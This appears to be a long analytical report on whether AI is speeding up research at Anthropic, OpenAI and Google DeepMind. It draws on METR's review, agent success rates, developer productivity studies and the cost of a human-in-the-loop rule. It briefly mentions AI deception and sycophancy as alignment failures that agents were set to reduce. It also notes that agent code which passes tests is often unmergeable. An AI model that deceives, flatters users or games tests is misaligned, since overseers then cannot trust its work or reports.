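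The backward calculation also counts any speedup from extra computing power as the researchers' own. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a laboratory whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. For example, under Greenblatt's exponents, a 2.5x research speedup requires a researcher uplift of 5.3x if computing power grew as usual, but only 3x if the laboratory also doubled its experimental computing power beyond the usual growth. Outsiders can't easily tell which case is closer to the truth, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

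## Has research inside AI laboratories become measurably faster?

The calculations so far estimate how much faster research has become from how much faster coding has become, using exponents that nobody has measured well. A more direct method is to measure how quickly a laboratory's models improve and compare that with earlier years. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published internal data on whether their research had sped up. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind saw no significant speedup. OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed.

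### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, headcounts, staff surveys and data on computing power. Anthropic also showed it forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

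METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic said it had removed most of the key evidence because the details could help other AI developers speed up. METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what Anthropic had removed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

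Even the full evidence might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to read it. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

### What "twice as fast" measures

Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. News reports tended to omit this condition. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

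The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks (sets of test tasks) into one number per model, using item response theory, a method that also serves to grade school exams. In its simplest form, the chance that a model solves a task is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the task. A model whose ability equals the difficulty solves the task half the time, and one whose ability is two units higher solves it 88% of the time. The calculation finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, explains that a model doesn't need to have taken every test, so old and new models can share a scale even if they faced mostly different tasks.

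METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on the index rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The scale is also uncertain, because ability has no natural unit like minutes or metres. Suppose one model solves only easy tasks, the next also solves medium ones, and a third also solves hard ones. Whether progress sped up depends on whether the step from medium to hard is larger than the step from easy to medium, and comparing them requires an assumption about how difficulties are spread. When METR varied such assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index is therefore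 evidence of some acceleration, but isn't enough on its own to show whether it was slight or nearly threefold. METR's central figure also draws on the redacted evidence.

### A lasting change or a single jump?

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding newer internal models raised an Anthropic estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

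dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the points quite well. A jump that came from introducing a larger kind of model is not evidence that researchers work faster, so on this reading only the steeper slope could reflect help from AI. The graph has too few points to show which reading is right.

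METR's estimate also fell from 1.9x to 1.4x when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have come from a change in training that OpenAI had made a year earlier, rather than from coding agents. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models show no speedup that year but a similar one in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, since agents were not good enough then.

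This would also explain the 1.4x, because the other developers had already sped up during METR's baseline period. But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up this kind of training much later. METR's account of late 2025 is partly compatible with nostalgebraist's, since METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role then, but they disagree about what has kept the pace up since.

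### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. By that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

METR based this figure on judgement rather than calculation. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) also stresses this point in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR then weighed the remaining explanations using interviews and internal data, most of which Anthropic redacted. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the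 acceleration was due to AI, and METR gave little weight to the informal polls in which they put their own speedup at about 12x.

Tadepalli objects that ruling out computing power for training doesn't rule out computing power for experiments. He uses Greenblatt's exponents, under which a K-fold increase in both researchers' productivity and their computing power for experiments speeds up research by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Researchers' productivity then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Splitting METR's 80% in that proportion attributes 44% to AI and 36% to the extra chips, which leaves 20% for everything else.

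The split depends on chips being available at a steady price. Extra chips for experiments have to be bought or taken from other uses, such as serving customers, and each addition probably costs more. By Tadepalli's numbers, AI would regain its 80% share if the marginal cost of computing rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which he considers unlikely. One researcher METR interviewed described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". This suggests that extra computing power would be valuable, but it doesn't show how much of it Anthropic bought.

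A measure of how much faster people work with AI has to leave out the effect of the extra chips, even if AI's help is the reason for buying them. A forecast of AI progress can reasonably credit AI for those chips.

### Anthropic's own estimate in August

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had already given a more modest estimate, describing AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to set a threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra explains that the policy compares overall progress with its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects twice that rate and the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than more computing power.

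The private version of the risk report was less definite. Brinsa describes its central estimate as just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97x, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

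In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97x and 2x is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, so the evidence could not show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

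The August report was still an improvement on February's. In its May review, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job by itself.

### Why agent hours are not a speedup

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or almost 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked.

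An hour of agent runtime can save a person several hours or almost nothing, so this figure should not be read as a 3.1x speedup, or as 4.1x by adding the human's own day. Suppose one researcher has four agents watch four training runs for six hours each during an eight-hour workday. By hand, the researcher would have looked at each run for ten minutes, so 24 agent hours save 40 minutes. The day's work would have taken 8 hours 40 minutes without AI, a speedup of 1.08x. A colleague spends one hour of an eight-hour day directing and checking one agent, which takes two hours to do an analysis that would have taken the colleague six. The colleague's work would have taken 13 hours without AI, a speedup of 1.63x with a twelfth of the agent time.

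Runtime also includes failed attempts and several agents trying the same problem, and some of the work may be Cadillac tasks. Spending is a similarly unreliable measure of research speed. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices the company charges customers. In November the company reported $2,400. Spending roughly quadrupled, but research at OpenAI presumably didn't become four times as fast.

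The number of experiments is closer to a measure of output. At OpenAI, researchers who ran experiments ran more of them each in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot over that period, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from agents.

Events that August also show how a count of experiments can hide a delay. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, Astra-class models' share of the chips in one group of training workloads fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the chips stayed in use even though work on the newest models had slowed.

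OpenAI's most direct sign of saved time is small. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions in a main internal support channel also declined. When an agent fixes such a problem, it saves time for both the researcher who would have waited for an answer and the colleague who would have given it, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much.

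### How often do agents succeed without help?

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. It estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and left out sessions where the result was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

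The later report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), shows that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

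We can turn these rates into rough speedups with a few assumptions. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, instructing the agent takes 10 minutes, and checking its result takes 20. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. With a 46% success rate, the average time is 30 + 0.54 × 180 = 127 minutes instead of 180, a speedup of 1.42x.

| Tasks | Success without help | Average human time for a three-hour task | Speedup factor |
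|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours, March 2026 | 23% | 169 minutes | 1.07x |
| Two to four hours, October 2026 | 46% | 127 minutes | 1.42x |
| Code that runs models for users | 25% | 165 minutes | 1.09x |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 68 minutes | 2.65x |

Under these assumptions, the researcher breaks even when the agent succeeds 17% of the time. The model understates the agent's value because a researcher can often rescue a failed attempt with a correction, but overstates it by assuming that 20 minutes is enough to notice every failure. The actual success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers keep the least suitable tasks for themselves, agents would do worse on the job as a whole.

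These figures help explain OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows a person to step in, an agent can meet it while failing most half-day tasks on its own.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

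Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion from METR's in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety and security report on a new model. The October report found no significant speedup in the laboratory's own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind put down to increases in computing power and in its own investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the AI or contribute to the work.

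By contrast, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The phrase usually suggests AI that builds its successors by itself, but the article uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models.

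Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, and Kavukcuoglu linked AI's help to the faster schedule. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster research, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. He may also have had newer models in mind than those in the October report. The interview includes no number, so the October report remains the better evidence.

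### Can all three laboratories be right?

Much of the apparent conflict could disappear if Google DeepMind's researchers became faster without a visible effect on its models. Suppose AI multiplied their total output by 1.5. By Greenblatt's formula, with the usual growth in computing power, research on algorithms would become 1.5^0.55, or 1.25x, as fast. Since he credits algorithms with two thirds of progress, the models would improve about 1.17x as fast. An index whose estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analyst's assumptions could easily miss a 17% change.

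The same calculation makes Anthropic's 2x figure look high. Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5x researcher uplift in the spring would make Anthropic's models improve only about 1.4x as fast. The uplift may have grown by October, Anthropic may have bought more computing power for experiments, or the exponents in the calculation may be wrong.

Computing power complicates the comparison at all three companies, because two laboratories with equally fast researchers could progress at different rates if one had more chips. Google DeepMind names computing power as a cause of Argon's high score, and OpenAI warns that it may explain some of the extra experiments. At Anthropic, METR ruled out computing power used in training as the cause, but not computing power used for other purposes.

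Bottlenecks could also differ between labs. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main limit on its progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check whether it would apply to other labs.

Public research gives some reason for caution. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR study from August, examined how quickly algorithms have improved, including in contests to train a small language model or an image classifier as fast as possible. AI contributed to some records in both contests, but the pace of improvement showed no clear change, unlike the pace of discovering software vulnerabilities or mathematical results. The researchers found this puzzling, since others had reported in January that a simple AI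 system could improve on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried. Contest entrants work on small models with few chips, so their records are weak evidence about a large laboratory, but they do show that AI can produce new results without making a field advance noticeably faster.

There may also be real differences between the companies. Anthropic's contributors merge about eight times as much code per person as before AI, and its employees may hand over more work to AI than Google DeepMind's do. If so, Google DeepMind could see a similar acceleration later. Each company currently uses its own index. A common one, with the same tasks and the same method of dating internal models, would allow a fair comparison.

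### Assisted researchers and independent agents

METR's 2x figure covers every way Anthropic uses AI. Brinsa describes METR's account as mainly about AI helping people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. But "helping" includes supervised delegation, and METR doesn't separate the effects of delegation and of using AI only to answer questions.

Google DeepMind's 88% includes both changes that a person mostly wrote and changes that an agent wrote after a few instructions. The other 12% were not necessarily unattended, because someone may have reviewed them before they went into use. OpenAI's figures come closest to isolating the work of agents. The 46% is what agents finish alone after a researcher has chosen the task, and the intervention rate is how often a person had to step in on longer tasks.

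At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. The company sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using categories developed by Epoch AI. Every kind grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

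## What does an expert gain when AI acts instead of only answering?

The laboratories' figures combine every way of using AI, from asking a question to handing over a week's work. Measuring what an expert gains by letting AI act requires comparing modes of use, which is difficult because the modes and the models changed together. A developer who accepted suggested lines of code in 2022 and directs agents today works differently, but also has a far better model. METR's developer trials don't compare modes either, because they tested AI against no AI. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that developers in the first trial used a fairly limited agent interactively and didn't leave it to work alone.

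### From suggestions to agents

The most direct comparison is a small controlled experiment with 24 developers, who did tasks typical for newcomers to an existing codebase. They used GitHub Copilot either as an assistant that answers questions or as an agent that carries out the work. The agent cut average task time by 61.7%, a 2.61x speedup. The developers also reported a much lower workload, but their code wasn't significantly more correct. With the agent, they shifted from actively collaborating to passively supervising, so they may have saved some of the time by skipping checks. Newcomers to a codebase also probably gain more from AI than its maintainers do.

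Suproteem Sarkar, a researcher at the University of Chicago, studied the same change in real companies. He compared 24 organisations that used the code editor Cursor with eight similar ones that didn't, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). After Cursor made its agent the default way of working, the first group merged 39% more pull requests relative to the second.

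Like Cui and colleagues' count of pull requests, this measures output, not speed. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, the average number of lines and files in a merged change stayed about the same, so the developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces. They also didn't undo merged changes significantly more often, at least in the short run.

The weakest part of the design is the comparison group, which has only eight organisations, so one large project or round of layoffs could noticeably change the result. *Cursor Enterprise Case Studies*, a critical review of Cursor's marketing, adds that the data come from the company's own platform and cover only the 15 weeks after the change. Cursor's president also cautioned that no single metric yet captures the economic effect of AI on software engineering.

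Sarkar also found that experienced developers accepted more of the agent's work. They were more likely to ask for a plan before any code. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that people who planned first accepted more of the results. This fits the idea that delegating is a skill, but experienced developers may also have chosen tasks that suited the agent better.

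### Three generations of tools

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three kinds of tool between 2022 and 2026:

- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, which is answer-only use.
- An interactive agent edits files and runs tests while the developer watches and approves the changes. This ranges from step-approved use to closely supervised delegation.
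- An autonomous agent takes a whole task and returns a pull request for the developer to review, which is supervised delegation.

They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison, because many who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

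The outcome in the table is the number of commits, which are saved bundles of related changes.

| Tools in use | Commits compared with no AI | Gain from adding the newest tool |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | 2.4x | 1.71x |
| All three | 2.8x | 1.17x |

Interactive agents gave the largest gain, and autonomous agents added only a sixth more. This suggests that developers get most of the benefit of letting AI act while they are still watching it. However, developers had had little time to reorganise their work around autonomous agents, since the first major one on GitHub appeared only in May 2025.

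The table also doesn't fully separate the effect of the mode from the effect of the model. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains followed the release dates of major models, so part of the 1.71x comes from better models rather than the change to agents. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, although the matching reduces this problem. Reassuringly, the autocomplete estimate lies within the 6% to 46% interval from the randomized experiments by Cui and colleagues.

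### Why most of the extra code doesn't reach users

The gains shrink at each step from writing code to publishing a program.

| Output | Gain for developers using all the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

A release is a finished version of a program that people can install. The 1.3x figure covers only autocomplete and interactive agents, because Demirer and colleagues didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, according to a summary by MIT Sloan.

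Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of production functions. At every stage, people combine the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the earlier output and this human effort, which makes the two strong complements. If a stage depends equally on both and human effort stays the same, the CES formula used earlier for coding and thinking implies that twice as much code multiplies the stage's output by 1.21, and unlimited code by only 1.26.

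This may be the closest thing to a measurement of the elasticity that Kwa had to assume for research at Anthropic. With the same equal weights, eight times as much code would be worth only about 1.26x, far below Kwa's 2.83x. An important difference is that Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at each later stage fixed, while Kwa lets researchers move the hours they save into thinking. Publishing software also isn't the same as research. Still, the estimate is a reason to doubt that large increases in code mean similar increases in finished work.

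The model also shows why it helps when AI does more than typing. Autocomplete speeds up only the first of the six stages, so its overall gain still depends on the other five. An agent that returns a complete pull request has done the first four stages, leaving only two. A modest gain near the end can therefore matter more than a huge one at the start.

Even released software may not benefit users. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps from mid-2025 across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them.

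*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) found that projects sped up for only about two months after adopting Cursor. The main results were similar whether a project adopted Cursor before or after the editor gained its agent. This is some evidence against agents making a large, lasting difference to whole projects, though the first version of the agent was much weaker than today's.

### Two models on one task

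*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids the main problems of METR's second developer trial, in which people refused to work without AI and held back the tasks where it would help most. In the pilot, all participants did the same task with AI, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and participants were judged on how much they reduced its running time. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8x (8 ÷ 4.4).

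The pilot measures how much a better model helps when a human still directs the work, not the speedup over working without AI, because both groups used AI. Compared with working without AI, Fable 5 would make people about 3.6x as fast on this task if Opus 4.6 had already made them twice as fast, and 1.8x as fast if Opus 4.6 had given no speedup.

Optimising a script is also a favourable case for AI, because a computer can measure every attempt within minutes or hours. The result may also depend on when a good idea turned up. If one change halves the running time and seven further hours of adjustments achieve almost nothing, a group that finds this change in the second hour instead of the fourth looks twice as fast, although it may be no better at the rest of the work. METR (2026) raised this problem about optimisation in general in July, writing that uneven returns make the progress of both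 people and agents harder to measure.

In July, METR proposed valuing an AI's optimisation work in money, so that the measure includes the cost of labour and of computing power for experiments. The measure covers only AI working by itself, and METR expects people assisted by AI to do significantly better in some cases. Finding out how often requires comparing a person using a model with the same model alone.

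### What does the human add?

Older experiments on this question mostly tested people who received advice from a model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 of them. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

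Two of the experiments illustrate why. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In the other, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The people classifying birds were better at the task than the AI and could probably tell when to trust it, while those judging reviews were worse than the AI and probably overruled it when it was right.

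These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and few involved anything like an agent. Most concerned decisions, such as whether a review was fake. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of humans and AI did better when the task was to create something, but only about a tenth of their data covered such tasks. In a later experiment that fits this pattern, people who made advertisements with an AI agent produced 73% more per person than people teamed with another human. They also wrote better text, but their images were worse.

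By the same logic, experts should add the most where they still know more than the AI. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers use Cursor. Some tried to hand over the whole task, and others gave the agent one part at a time. The main obstacle to using the agent well was that it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge, as in METR's first trial.

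The advantage can disappear when somebody has already defined the problem precisely. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, on AI agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents had to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

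That result is strong evidence that agents can do useful research without step-by-step help if they have a score to improve. It doesn't show that they can do without people, because the failures were already well characterised and much of the work of deciding what to fix and how to measure it was done. Agents can also try many methods and keep the best, while a researcher's idea has to be judged before it is tested.

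Agents are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

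Agreement among experts was 77%, so the labels are debatable and the test can't measure small differences in judgement. Still, models that became much better at coding over those months didn't become better at this kind of judgement. So when an expert chooses the question and agents carry out the work, each does the part they are better at.

People also still have to bring AI's work up to a usable standard. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index, tasks from its own employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Owen (2026), also at Epoch, concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval. A flawed draft can still save an expert a lot of time, but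 only if finding and fixing its faults takes less time than doing the task by hand.

### When a machine can check the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher.

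One person could not have reviewed that much work in 11 days, but a program called a proof checker can verify the steps. It accepts only steps that follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. If an agent makes a mistake, the checker rejects the step and the agent tries again, without taking any of the researcher's time. A person mainly has to check that the formal statement and the definitions it uses mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem, which is a small part of the whole.

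The theorem was also a good target because people had proved it in the 1990s. The agents had to translate and complete a known argument, and nobody had to judge whether it was worth pursuing.

METR's script task has a similar advantage, because a clock shows whether an attempt worked. Most research is harder to check automatically. A test can confirm that an analysis runs, but not that it answers the question or that the data were suitable. Ordinary software lies in between. According to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects.

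### How many agents can one person direct?

When people have to check the work, their attention limits how many agents they can use. Suppose an agent needs 100 minutes for a task, and the expert spends 20 minutes writing instructions and reviewing the result. While one agent works, the expert can attend to five others, so six agents fill the expert's day and a seventh would only wait for review.

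If the task takes three hours by hand, an expert with six agents finishes one every 20 minutes, a speedup of 9x. An expert who waits for one agent needs two hours, a speedup of 1.5x. Making the agents twice as fast would help the second expert but not the first, who is already busy all day and gains only if each task needs less attention.

The 9x speedup also assumes that every result is usable. If half of them fail and the expert does those tasks by hand, the average task takes 20 + 90 = 110 minutes and the speedup is only 1.64x. That failure rate is plausible, since OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October. The calculation also ignores the concentration lost in switching between six jobs.

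Better models don't automatically reduce the attention that each task needs. Progress is often measured by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) warned in January that a model's time horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to it. When reliability is critical and errors are hard to see, a model may need to succeed at least 98% of the time before delegation is worthwhile.

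METR also expects that an agent that needs half as many interventions will fail in more complicated ways. For example, an agent that used to get stuck four times and need ten minutes of help each time may now get stuck twice and need 20 minutes each time, so the expert still spends 40 minutes helping. To turn time horizons into speedups, METR would need records of how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

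Code review already seems to limit output at some companies. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams in 2025. According to Dubach's personal website, teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Their pull requests were 154% larger, review time rose 91%, and bugs rose 9%. These are correlations from a company with a product to sell, and teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways. Still, they suggest that the 39% increase in pull requests that Sarkar found doesn't necessarily mean 39% more finished work.

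An expert could do less checking by having a second AI model review the first one's work, or by reading only the riskiest parts. This saves time if the second model catches most of the serious errors, but the expert then has less direct knowledge of a result they are responsible for.

Even when review takes little time, some parts of a project can't run side by side. METR (2026) described a tabletop exercise in March in which its researchers pretended to have agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours. Writing and running code took minutes, short experiments took hours, and peer review, long training runs and collecting data from people took days to weeks. Today people write code while they wait for feedback or data, but when agents write the code in minutes, most of the project is spent waiting.

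For example, suppose a project needs ten days of coding and analysis and ten days of waiting for feedback and data, and five of the waiting days overlap with the coding and analysis. The project takes 15 days. If agents cut the coding and analysis to one day, the project still takes at least the ten days of waiting, so the speedup is at most 1.5x. The researcher could start a second project during the wait, which would raise their output but wouldn't make the first result arrive sooner.

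## How much speed would a rule that keeps a human in the loop give up?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that compares experts under a human-in-the-loop restriction with experts who may delegate, so the speed lost to the rule has to be calculated. The calculation compares how fast the same researcher works when they must carry out or approve every action and when they may also delegate whole tasks to agents and review the results. The AI model and the work are the same in both cases.

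*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models a similar choice, in which AI agents either work independently or may only assist people as "co-pilots". Independent agents can also serve as co-pilots, so the restriction can only remove options. But a theoretical model of a whole economy can't show how many hours a research team would lose.

### One week's work, with and without the rule

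Suppose a researcher has work that would take 40 hours without AI. Coding takes 40% of that time, reading 15%, analysis 15% and judgement 30%. Judgement here includes choosing questions, deciding what results mean and talking to colleagues.

| Kind of work | Hours without AI | Speedup under the rule | Hours under the rule | Speedup with delegation | Hours with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
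| Coding | 16 | 1.2x | 13.3 | 3x | 5.3 |
| Reading | 6 | 1.5x | 4 | 3x | 2 |
| Analysis | 6 | 1.2x | 5 | 2x | 3 |
| Judgement | 12 | 1x | 12 | 1x | 12 |
| All work | 40 | 1.17x | 34.3 | 1.79x | 22.3 |

The rule would give up a factor of about 1.5 in speed (1.79 ÷ 1.17). Delegation saves 12 more hours than assistance under the rule, eight of them in coding.

The effect on research progress is smaller, because progress also depends on computing power. If computing power stays the same and labour has Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the rule slows research by a factor of 1.54^0.55, or about 1.3. A laboratory that follows the rule would take about 15 months to do what it could otherwise do in a year.

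Some speedups in the table are better supported than others. The 1.2x for coding under the rule is close to the results of code-completion trials at Google and elsewhere. The 3x for delegated coding is roughly 1.2 times 2.61, the speed advantage of an agent over an assistant in the small experiment with 24 developers. The 1.5x for reading is a little above the gains from literature tools when people checked the output, because everyday reading needs less checking. The figures for analysis and delegated reading are guesses, since nobody has timed either with the checking included.

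Keeping judgement at 1x in both columns fits how people use agents now. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so experts may gain more from delegation than the 24 developers did on tasks typical for newcomers.

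### How do researchers divide their time?

The calculation needs the share of time that each task took before AI, and there is little evidence on this. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, talked to eight AI researchers from industry, nonprofits and universities. Their descriptions suggested that planning and forming hypotheses take relatively little time, while coding and debugging take a lot, even for senior people who also manage others.

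Owen also asked what would happen if AI could carry out a well-defined experiment, such as replacing one component of a model and measuring the effect. One researcher thought this would automate 60% of their time. Another expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project", because that part of the work was not very complicated. These are researchers' own estimates from 2024, but they show how much the share of time saved may differ between researchers.

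Software developers seem to spend much less time on code. DX's *The gap between developers’ ideal and actual workdays* summarises the study *Time Warp* (2025), in which developers spent 11% of their working week coding and 9% debugging. Communication and meetings took 12%, design 6% and code review 5%, and many smaller activities took up the rest. A researcher with the same habits would spend only 20% of the week on coding and debugging.

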